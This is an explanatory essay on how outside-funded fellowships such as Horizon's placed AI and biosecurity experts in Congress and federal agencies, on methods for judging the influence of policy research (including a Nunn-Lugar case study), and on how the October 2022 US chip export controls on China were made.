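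The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits lend staff to federal agencies. The Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains that an agency can pay all, part or none of the cost. A donor can therefore cover the rest. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, allow assignments of up to two years. An older federal guide, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, told agencies not to use the scheme to help people change careers or to offer participants permanent jobs. A fellowship meant to start people on careers in government is in tension with that advice.

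Outside groups were paying congressional fellows long before AI became a widespread concern. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has a directory of fellows going back to 1973. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, started in 2015, according to its *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 people in its 2026 group, who advise their offices on subjects including AI and export controls.

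Congress has poorly enforced its rules on fellows. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), compared AAAS's directory with the Senate's files. The directory listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, and only 30% of those fellows had filed both required forms. The House collected no forms. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Stretton asked a House committee to adopt the Senate's disclosure rules, put the records online, and bar former fellows from lobbying their old offices for a year.

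### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

Zwetsloot had helped launch CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and recruited staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. There were few programmes he could send them to. He had no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy agreed to host a fellowship on a trial basis and invited the first applications in 2021.

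Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records a $2,869,940 award for the first group in January 2022. That is about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, including training and grants to some of the hosts. Open Philanthropy published their names and backgrounds, which give this breakdown:

| Host | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and other non-profits | 7 | 3 |
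| Federal agencies | 1 | 2 |
| Congress | 2 | 0 |

Only three of the ten AI fellows started in government. One went to the federal cybersecurity agency, one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee and one, Max Katz, to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Katz had a doctorate in physics and had worked at Nvidia, where he helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers. Few Senate offices could have hired someone with his background from their own budgets.

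In 2022 the programme became a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with Zwetsloot as executive director. It spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence. Zwetsloot said Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one funder among several, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy named two others, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. But tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, of which $11.8 million (39%) came from Good Ventures. Good Ventures' true share could be higher, because Horizon has also received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from other donors.

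The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was placing another 35 in 2026, its largest group so far. The total of about 115 is more than half of the 200 people whom 80,000 Hours had hoped would start government careers, but it includes biotechnology specialists and people who went to think tanks. Horizon has also made grants. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, an entry in a grants database, lists $240,000 for TechCongress and $150,000 for AAAS.

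Horizon says every fellow has found a placement and a large majority stay in policy or public service afterwards. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation that recommends Horizon to donors, reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed. Several current and former fellows told Founders Pledge that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. Working at a think tank also counts as staying in policy, so these figures do not show how many former fellows work for the government.

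### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, as the Senate was working out how to regulate AI, Politico's long investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the fellowships to public attention. Much of it was about Horizon, though it also covered RAND and British AI policy.

Politico found that Horizon fellows worked for Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies developing advanced AI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and the House Science Committee. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives.

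Politico inferred from this that fellows seemed to be helping to write AI bills. Its main evidence was Open Philanthropy's description of the job, which included "drafting legislation". Politico did not identify a provision that any fellow had written. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired full-time, had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act.

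Politico's headline claim that the network "took over Washington" went well beyond this evidence. The following week, Lazzaro (2023) went further in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's public website.

### Conflicts of interest, licensing and present harms

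Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy had close ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

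Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. These replies largely answer the charge that the funder wanted to make money, but not the concern about policy, because Open Philanthropy had strong views on the dangers of AI whether or not it stood to profit.

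Stretton's principle, applied strictly, would keep most AI fellows from working on AI. He had addressed this problem in his testimony to the House committee, saying that the programmes exist to educate fellows, not to give offices free labour. He wanted Congress to pay for more expert staff of its own. His position is consistent, and it shows that the rules are awkward, because Congress allows outside fellowships for the education they give fellows, while offices want fellows mainly because the offices lack experts of their own.

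Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to licensing because she feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licences that only a few companies could obtain, which would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Levine answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the companies building them and spare smaller developers, whose systems are less dangerous. That is true of a start-up that never builds such a model, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually need the same licence and have far less money to pay for it. However, the two companies did not agree on licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

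Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also thought the network would distract Congress from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. RAND's spokesman said analysts could discuss both kinds of risk at once. Venkatasubramanian replied that Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly: "There's a sense that we get one shot". If so, time spent on future catastrophes leaves less for present harms.

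The first group of fellows only partly fits this criticism. Several had worked at centres that study extreme risks, including GovAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. But Michael Yang, who had researched algorithmic fairness, joined a project on equity in government technology. Krystal Jackson had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives. That group was one of several that later briefed Congress on AI and civil rights as a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network.

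### Who chose the fellows?

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not test applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no "active role in screening, training, or placement", even while it housed the programme.

The early rounds selected partly for interest in Open Philanthropy's priorities. In 2021, Open Philanthropy looked for applicants whose interests were sufficiently aligned with its longtermist goals, and the application form asked them to explain the connection. An August 2022 document found by Politico still mentioned candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but added that they did not need any particular worldview. Horizon's site no longer had that wording by October 2023. Zwetsloot's statement may have been accurate for Horizon in 2023, but it is misleading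 about how the programme chose its first fellows.

The programme's independence from its funder is harder to judge. Zwetsloot said he had run the programme independently from the beginning, but according to Open Philanthropy's page, extending a fellowship required the agreement of the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's agreement may have been a formality, since it was paying.

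Horizon and Open Philanthropy had a stronger defence on placements. Fellows and hosts had to choose each other, so no donor could force a fellow on an unwilling senator. Programme staff could still influence placements by suggesting hosts and making introductions. Horizon also refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. This would exclude a donor who wanted a licensing law, but probably not one who wanted more people in Congress to take catastrophic risks seriously.

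### Criticism from the right in 2025

In 2023 the critics mostly feared that fellows would help the big AI companies. Two years later, the conservative Washington Examiner focused on fellows' work on limiting chip sales to China. Its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed out that many effective altruists support such limits, and found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned export controls. One had supported the controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues them. Both received offers to stay in government.

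The Washington Examiner also reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Even if the fellow did, Banks could have already wanted tighter limits on chip sales and picked a fellow who understood them, since hosts choose their fellows.

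Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows and donors come from across the political spectrum. The Washington Examiner's own count partly supports this, with nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows from Horizon. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Placing people with both parties makes it hard to describe Horizon as partisan, though it doesn't show that those people disagree about AI.

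Host offices do not appear to have changed their practice in response to either round of criticism. None of the offices that answered Politico said it would stop taking fellows or restrict their work, and Horizon's largest group of fellows came later. By summer 2026, Horizon was recruiting for 2027, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026).

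One House member is trying a different approach, apparently because of the shortage of expertise rather than the criticism. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, reported that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting an AI fellow directly onto his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Zwetsloot had told Politico three years earlier that he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary once government offices had their own experts. The House had barely started to hire them by 2026, when no other member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI.

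### Did a fellow change a decision?

To show that a fellow changed a decision, researchers could look for a draft bill that changed after the fellow worked on it, along with a colleague's account of what the office would otherwise have done. They could also compare offices that got a fellow with offices that interviewed the same person but didn't get them. Both groups wanted help, so differences in what they did later would be better evidence of the fellow's effect than a comparison with offices that never looked for a fellow.

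Neither kind of evidence appears to be public for Horizon's fellows, and the best-documented case comes from a different programme. In April 2016 Senator Lisa Murkowski publicly thanked Benjamin Reinke and others for months of work on a large energy bill, which never became law. Reinke was a fellow whom the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 that year. He had written on the society's blog that he had worked on the bill and several amendments, and the society had lobbied for nuclear provisions that ended up in the bill. POGO still could not tell which sections Reinke had worked on or what the bill would have looked like without him.

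Zwetsloot's best example is one of the first fellows, who helped run the health department's programme of free home COVID-19 tests and masks. The fellow worked in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff, so the fellowship plausibly made a difference, though this account comes from the fellowship's founder.

Zwetsloot expected most of the benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term", and to come from having enough people who can answer policymakers' questions about new technology. Searching legislation for clauses that fellows changed would miss most of those benefits. It might be better to ask congressional staff whom they call when an AI bill arrives, and whom they would have called without the fellow.

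## How the influence of policy research can be measured

Asking congressional staff whom they call about an AI bill would show who has their attention, but not what those calls changed. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the fellow or the report, and nobody can observe the latter. In *Looking both ways*, Newson, King and colleagues (2018) reviewed 144 studies that tried to connect health research with policy. They point out that there is no control group, that research is usually only one influence among many, and that its effects can take years to appear. Policymakers also tend to draw on a broad body of knowledge, so research in general may matter a great deal even when any single study matters little.

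The people who know most about a decision often can't or won't give a reliable account of it. Officials do much of their work in private, and researchers have reason to claim credit. The political scientist Donald Abelson writes in *Think Tanks by the Numbers* that the head of a Canadian think tank once admitted that measuring its effect on policy was "virtually impossible". Yet directors of several American think tanks often claim enormous influence when they are raising money.

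Even a close match between a report and a later law is weak evidence of influence, because think tanks often recommend what officials already want to do. *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways in which policymakers use research. Instrumental use means applying a finding directly to a problem. Conceptual use means that research changes how officials understand the problem. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a decision made for other reasons. Symbolic use can still affect the outcome, since a respectable study may help a senator win votes for a bill that didn't originate from the study.

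The political scientist Andrew Rich argued in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004) that research is most likely to shape policy early in a debate. Once politicians have taken sides, they mostly use it to defend the positions they already hold. If so, research gets the most public attention late in a debate, when it has the least effect on policy.

### Counting mentions and citations

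Reports, downloads, media appearances and invitations to testify are the easiest things to count, and CSET counts them in its annual reports. Abelson calls reports and testimony policy outputs and contrasts them with policy outcomes, the decisions policymakers make. Output counts measure how active a think tank is, but not whether anyone in government listened. Western News, describing Abelson's book *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, reports that think tanks have less influence than their media coverage suggests. A low count is also weak evidence of low influence, because a private briefing may reach the official who makes the decision and leave no public record.

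Reputation rankings also have weaknesses as a measure of influence. The University of Pennsylvania's Global Go To Think Tank Index ranked think tanks on more than a dozen criteria, with help from scholars and journalists. Abelson reports that people in the field widely consider the results arbitrary. The top think tanks are usually the largest and richest, and they use their rankings to raise more money, which can help them keep their reputation for influence. Canadian Book Review Annual's review of Abelson's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* notes that people also tend to think well of institutes that share their political views.

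Citations in policy documents look more promising, because they at least show that the document's writers found the research and thought it relevant. The main tool for counting them is Overton, a database launched in 2019 that collects policy documents and matches their references to academic papers and other policy documents. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 17.5 million documents Overton held in June 2025 and found that only 4.7% of government documents cited any scholarly work, compared with 31.0% of think tank documents.

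Overton counts think tank papers as policy documents, so a researcher can collect "policy citations" even if no government has noticed the work. Governments published 85.7% of the documents in the database but, judging by figures from Murat and colleagues, only about half of those that cite scholarship. Anyone using a citation count to judge influence on government should first exclude citations from non-government documents.

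The low government figure doesn't show that officials ignore research, since they may read it without citing it. The database also has gaps. Overton's *Using policy related metrics responsibly in research assessment* warns that it covers only public documents that the company has indexed, and that it can miss references to older books. Newson and colleagues obtained 86 documents on childhood obesity that the government of New South Wales, Australia, had produced between 2000 and 2015. They had to request 24 of these from the health ministry because they were not public. Of the 27 documents that cited peer-reviewed research on obesity, a search of public sources would have found only 21. The researchers didn't look for cabinet briefings, which were probably confidential. Searches of public sources presumably miss more in national security.

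When officials do cite research, the reason is often unclear. The obesity documents mostly cited it to support an argument or a chosen solution, and the researchers could not always tell whether the research had influenced anything. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes an earlier study of injury compensation policy in Victoria, Australia, in which every reference supported the policy. If officials had weighed conflicting evidence before deciding, some references would probably have contradicted the policy.

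American data suggest that party also matters. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced citations among about 2 million documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited policy documents that drew on science, those documents came most often from think tanks. This fits the idea that think tanks carry research to officials. But congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats held the majority, and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did.

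An election doesn't change what a think tank wrote the year before, so the committees were probably choosing research that suited them. But a new majority may also learn from the think tanks it trusts, and citations don't show whether a committee learned from the research or cited it only to support a view it already held. Overton itself calls citations "one narrow measure of evidence use".

### Asking the people involved

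Surveys and interviews can reveal the influence of a briefing that nobody cited. The results depend on whom the evaluator asks and on the evaluator's starting point. Some of the studies that Newson and colleagues reviewed start with a piece of research and trace its effects, while others start with a policy and trace its causes. They classed 68 studies as assessments of research impact, and 61 of these started with the research. Twenty-six of the 68 questioned only researchers, and five questioned only decision-makers. One evaluation of American asthma research surveyed 725 researchers and interviewed 16 people who used such research.

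Tracing forward from research suits a funder that wants to know what its money achieved, but it focuses on the research more than on other influences. Tracing back from a policy takes more account of elections, lobbying and events, though it may fail to isolate the effect of any one study. Newson and colleagues suggest combining the two. Officials may also forget where an idea came from, or prefer to say that they followed the evidence, so an evaluator would learn more by asking them soon after a decision than ten years later.

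Contribution analysis, a method associated with the evaluator John Mayne, gives such interviews more structure. The evaluator writes out a theory of change, gathers evidence on each step and looks for other explanations of the result. *Contribution of the Alive & Thrive–UNICEF advocacy efforts* used the method to study campaigns for better infant feeding policies in Southeast Asia. Its evaluators asked what the campaigners had done in each country, which policies had changed, what else was affecting those policies and what had driven progress.

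For a fellow in Congress, the chain of influence might be that the fellow knew something the office didn't, the office asked for advice, the draft bill changed as a result, and the change survived into law. If any step is false, the claim of influence fails, at least in that form. If every step holds, the evaluator can say that the fellow plausibly contributed, but not how much more likely the fellow made the law. *An evaluation of programmatic assessment across health professions education using contribution analysis* explains that the aim is to reduce uncertainty, not eliminate it.

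### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one event by comparing the evidence with what each rival explanation predicts. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, which differ in whether passing is necessary for accepting an explanation, sufficient, both or neither. The last column of the table below applies them to an invented claim that a think tank report changed a government rule.

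| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind (neither) | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The rule resembles the report |
| Hoop (necessary) | Still possible | Ruled out | Officials knew of the findings before they decided |
| Smoking gun (sufficient) | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | A memo records that officials changed the draft because of the report |
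| Doubly decisive (both) | Confirmed, and its rivals ruled out | Ruled out | Complete records of the drafting show the report to be the only possible source of the change |

Evaluators rarely find doubly decisive evidence, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, but several weaker tests can together support a conclusion. Collier illustrates this with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. Holmes rules out two suspects with hoop tests, and several straws in the wind then point to the remaining suspect, the horse. This works only if the list of suspects is complete, which a policy historian can seldom be sure of.

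People can also classify the same evidence as different tests. For example, the trainer was carrying a surgical knife. Someone who finds this extraordinary will treat it as a smoking gun that proves he meant to harm the horse, while someone who finds it only a bit odd will call it a straw in the wind. In a 2019 addendum, Collier noted two improvements on the original scheme. Researchers now recognise that rival explanations may both be true, and they can use probabilities instead of yes-or-no tests.

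### The Nunn-Lugar case

The Nunn-Lugar programme, which Muehlhauser treats as a model of successful technology governance, is a good case for trying the tests. By 2013 the programme had helped eliminate 7,616 nuclear warheads, according to Open Philanthropy. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation had funded the report behind the programme, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, by Ashton Carter of Harvard and colleagues. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) collects accounts of what happened, many by people who took part.

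In August 1991 a coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, failed. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, met Gorbachev a few days later and found him evasive about who had controlled the nuclear weapons during the coup. Nunn and Representative Les Aspin then proposed money to secure the weapons, along with humanitarian aid. They met so much opposition to helping the Soviet Union that they withdrew the plan.

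On 19 November Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter to brief Nunn and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Carter and the senators' aides stayed behind to draft a new bill. Two days later Carter gave the same briefing to a larger group of senators, and on 25 November the Senate approved $500 million by 86 votes to 8.

Nunn told a White House forum in 1995 that the report "had an astounding effect". But Carter and William Perry, a Stanford professor who also attended the first briefing, wrote in a later book that the two senators and their staff were already "working on a similar scheme". Whether these accounts show that the report was influential depends on what effect it is supposed to have had.

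The claim that the report gave the senators the idea fails a hoop test, because it can be true only if they did not already have the idea. The Commonwealth Club, a Californian public affairs forum, credits a foundation-funded team from Harvard and Stanford with conceiving the approach. But the aides already had a similar scheme, and Nunn had tried to pass one. Nunn traced his concern to 1975, when a guard at an American nuclear base in Germany told him that some of the people protecting the weapons were on drugs.

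However, the foundations may have influenced the senators before the report existed. *Case study: traits of contributors to a significant policy* reports that Nunn and Lugar already belonged to a Carnegie-backed group of experts that met regularly to discuss the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Those meetings may have helped shape their staff's scheme. If so, the credit would go to years of capacity-building rather than to one report. Capacity-building is closer to what Open Philanthropy was trying to do, but its influence is harder to demonstrate.

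Another possible claim is that the report won over enough senators to get the law passed in 1991. This passes its hoop test, because a group of senators heard the findings before the vote. Nunn's remark also supports it. He didn't say whom the report had astounded, but he probably meant his colleagues, since he had wanted such a law for months. It's safer to treat his remark as a strong straw in the wind than as close to a smoking gun, because he may have had a reason to be generous. He began by thanking one of the forum's organisers, Jane Wales, who had worked on these issues at Carnegie in 1991.

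The first bill failed and a similar one passed soon after Carter's briefings, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. But in the meantime Lugar had joined, bringing Republican support, and Soviet officials and analysts had come to Washington to ask for help. According to NTI (2012), an account by a nuclear security non-profit, senators heard from both the visiting Russians and the experts. Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had led to the law.

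How much these rival explanations matter depends partly on when the first bill was withdrawn. A National Defense University study that Soskis cites puts the withdrawal six days before Carter's first briefing. If that is right, most of the Soviet visits had already taken place and had not saved the bill, which makes the briefings look more important. But Nunn remembered withdrawing the bill in late September. In that case, the visits fell between the two bills and could explain the change of mind just as well.

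The report may have worked partly by winning Lugar's support, in which case his support is not a rival explanation. One of Nunn's aides wrote that the briefing impressed Lugar, who then agreed to help revive the plan. In another account, Lugar had been following the issue and offered to help.

Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the report, but almost certainly not as fast. This seems the best reading of the evidence. Speed mattered because Congress was about to adjourn for the year and the Soviet Union collapsed two weeks after President George H. W. Bush signed the law. The best evidence about the votes would be a record of what the senators said at the second briefing. Carter and Perry wrote that not all the support there came from concern about the weapons, and that Nunn had sworn Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

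Probabilities make it easier to see how much rests on judgement. Andrew Bennett's article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) notes that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, in which each piece of evidence changes the odds of a claim:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

This illustration, in which all the numbers are invented, starts with even odds that Congress would not have passed the law in 1991 without the report. If that claim is true, Nunn had an 80% chance of praising the report so warmly, compared with 40% if it is false, so his remark raises the odds to 2 to 1. The aides had a 50% chance of already working on a similar scheme if the claim is true and a 75% chance if it is false, so their earlier work lowers the odds to 2 × (50 ÷ 75), or about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 57%.

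A reader who thinks senators praise most reports this way might replace the 40% with 70%. That change alone lowers the probability from above 50% to 43%, which makes the claim probably false.

### Expected benefit

A funder deciding on a grant can't wait for this kind of evidence, so it has to estimate the benefit in advance. The usual formula is:

expected net benefit = (change in probability × value of the policy) − cost of the grant

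Suppose a foundation considers a $5 million grant to a think tank, and the policy it wants would be worth $20 billion to society. These numbers are also invented. The grant breaks even if it raises the policy's chance of passing by 0.025 percentage points ($5 million ÷ $20 billion), or one chance in 4,000. If it raises the chance from 30% to 30.1%, the expected benefit is 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million, four times the cost.

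This is a legitimate way to reason, and it explains why a funder might sensibly pay for a whole research centre without expecting any particular law to change. But no evaluation could confirm the 0.1 points, because detecting a difference that small reliably would require comparing more than three million policies that had such a grant with as many that did not. The result of a single case is almost no evidence either way, since the think tank can say it helped if the policy passes, and failure was the most likely result anyway.

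The value of the policy is just as hard to check. A funder that values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $10 trillion needs only one chance in two million to justify the same $5 million. Sometimes the right figure is much smaller. If the $20 billion policy would have passed a year later anyway, the grant can gain only one year of it. If each year is worth $1 billion, an extra 0.1 points is worth $1 million, which is less than the grant. This smaller figure is the right one for a case like Nunn-Lugar, where the report probably brought forward a law that might have come anyway, unless the delay itself would have been disastrous. The value could also be negative, because the policy might be harmful.

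In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's 2020 post, Muehlhauser wrote that each piece of work he admired had presumably improved the odds of a good outcome only very slightly, and that some uncertainty usually remained about whether its effect was good or bad. He also accepted that Open Philanthropy might never support anything as consequential as the work behind Nunn-Lugar.

A funder can make its reasoning easier to test by predicting successes large enough to notice across many grants. Suppose each of the 37 grants in the 2020 post had an independent 5% chance of a success as conspicuous as Nunn-Lugar. The chance of seeing no such success would be 0.95^37, or about 15%, so seeing none would count somewhat against the funder. If each grant had only a 0.1% chance, the funder would see no such success 96% of the time, so seeing none would be almost no evidence about whether the grants were worth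 making.

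## The October 2022 controls on chip exports to China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department cut China off from the best chips for training AI and the most advanced American chipmaking machines. Several of the White House officials who planned these rules had come from CSET, which makes the rules the best available test of whether capacity-building changed government policy. CSET had also published its advice before the officials took office, so anyone can compare it with the policy they made.

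### What the rules forbade

According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which the analyst Gregory Allen wrote within days of the announcement, sellers now needed a licence to send China any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data exchange threshold exempted chips for video game consoles, which work alone, but covered those that data centres link together to train large AI models. Officials told sellers to expect a refusal, so the licence requirement was in practice a ban. It applied to every buyer in China, including American companies with data centres there.

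The rules also stopped American companies from selling China the machines that make advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, this meant roughly the 16-nanometre generation and anything newer (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). Memory chips had separate limits. Chinese factories could still make chips of 28 nanometres and above, the sort used in washing machines. Another restriction covered the parts Chinese companies would need to build their own advanced chipmaking machines.

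Finally, "US persons" needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone living in the United States. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) reported that leading toolmakers had to stop servicing machines in Chinese factories, and that many of these machines need maintenance every couple of days.

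The parts of the policy depended on one another. A ban on chip sales alone would have given Chinese chip designers the customers Nvidia lost and the income to catch up. The other restrictions made it hard for those designers to get competitive chips made anywhere.

The rules reach factories outside the United States through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to products made abroad using certain American technology or software. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. Because TSMC's factory depends on American tools, TSMC needs an American licence to send the finished chip to China. If it ships the chip without one, it risks losing access to those tools. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who issued the rules, gave much the same example in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*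 (2022).

The ban on tools had no such reach, as Sheehan points out, so ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan could keep selling to China unless their own governments stopped them. Estevez was not very worried about this in the short run, because only American companies made the 11 or so kinds of tool on the list. He expected to reach a deal with the allies before foreign companies could develop their own versions. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to follow the American lead in January 2023.

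### What CSET had recommended

Carrick Flynn argued for export controls on chipmaking tools in February 2020. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020), he rejected new controls on most of the other things a government might restrict. General-purpose AI software, for example, was already free online, so controlling it would mainly hurt American companies and researchers.

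Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 94% of the market for chipmaking tools. One essential type of machine cost $116 million, and a single company built only a few dozen a year, so China could neither copy such machines easily nor smuggle them in.

But Flynn thought that wider controls on AI chips would be "counter productive" for the time being, because China would respond by making its own. He cited American limits on selling Intel's Xeon processors for a Chinese supercomputer, the TaihuLight. China used a chip of its own design instead, and the TaihuLight became the fastest computer in the world. Flynn thanked Matheny, then CSET's director, and Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, for their comments.

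Two months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) estimated in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that if the three countries refused to sell the tools, China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2%. They recommended that the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies made the most advanced chips, then keep selling them to China for peaceful commercial use, but not to its military or surveillance agencies. Chinese customers would have little reason to pay for a domestic industry, and democracies could decide which uses to allow. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* also recommended keeping China dependent on imported chips.

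| | Flynn and Khan in 2020 | The rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Keep selling them for peaceful commercial use | Refuse all buyers in China |
| Tools | Refuse licences, starting with lithography machines for chips of 45 nanometres and below | Refuse American tools for logic chips of about 16 nanometres and below, and for advanced memory |
| Allies | Act together with Japan and the Netherlands | Act first and persuade them afterwards |

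The rules were therefore tougher on chips than the papers had proposed, and in one respect gentler on tools. Flynn had written only that chips were "not yet" a promising target. He objected to controlling chips before tools, and the rules controlled both at once, so the difference over chips is a little smaller than it looks. But Khan and Flynn had wanted China to keep buying foreign chips even after it was cut off from the tools, and the rules restricted sales of the chips that matter most to AI.

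### How the rules were made

The fullest account is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous. The other main account is Chivvis's (2026) history of Biden's China policy for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Its passage on the chip controls relies on five interviews and cites The Wire China, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

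At least four people from CSET had joined the Biden administration by 2021. Matheny became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, a job split between the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology. He and four others had written *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a CSET report about working with allies on AI. Khan and Ben Buchanan, who had also written for CSET on the subject, joined the administration too, along with other former CSET staff.

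Another official, Chris McGuire, came from the National Security Commission on AI, where he had led research. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and Matheny sat on it. The commission's 2021 report recommended export controls on China. Gregory Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the issue.

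The group had instructions to work on controls for tools as early as Biden's transition. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the work, which later grew to cover AI chips. By summer 2021, according to Chivvis, a committee of cabinet-level officials had approved a strategy paper setting out the NSC team's approach, and a first version of the controls was ready late that year. Biden had signed off by early 2022.

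The controls still took until October, partly because the agencies disagreed about how far to go. The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted broad controls. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were more cautious. Treasury officials thought China would catch up anyway, and that it was better to have American technology inside Chinese systems, where it gave Washington some leverage. They also thought China would build its own industry sooner if the United States stopped selling the chips.

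This was close to what Flynn and Khan had argued about chips in 2020. By 2021 Khan was on the NSC staff, which was arguing for the opposite position.

Biden told his team to "use a scalpel" and keep the controls narrow, though on competition with China in general he said to "go for the jugular". He eventually supported the NSC's position. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy and won the cooperation it needed from the other departments. A former Commerce official said the group "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go" with the existing law.

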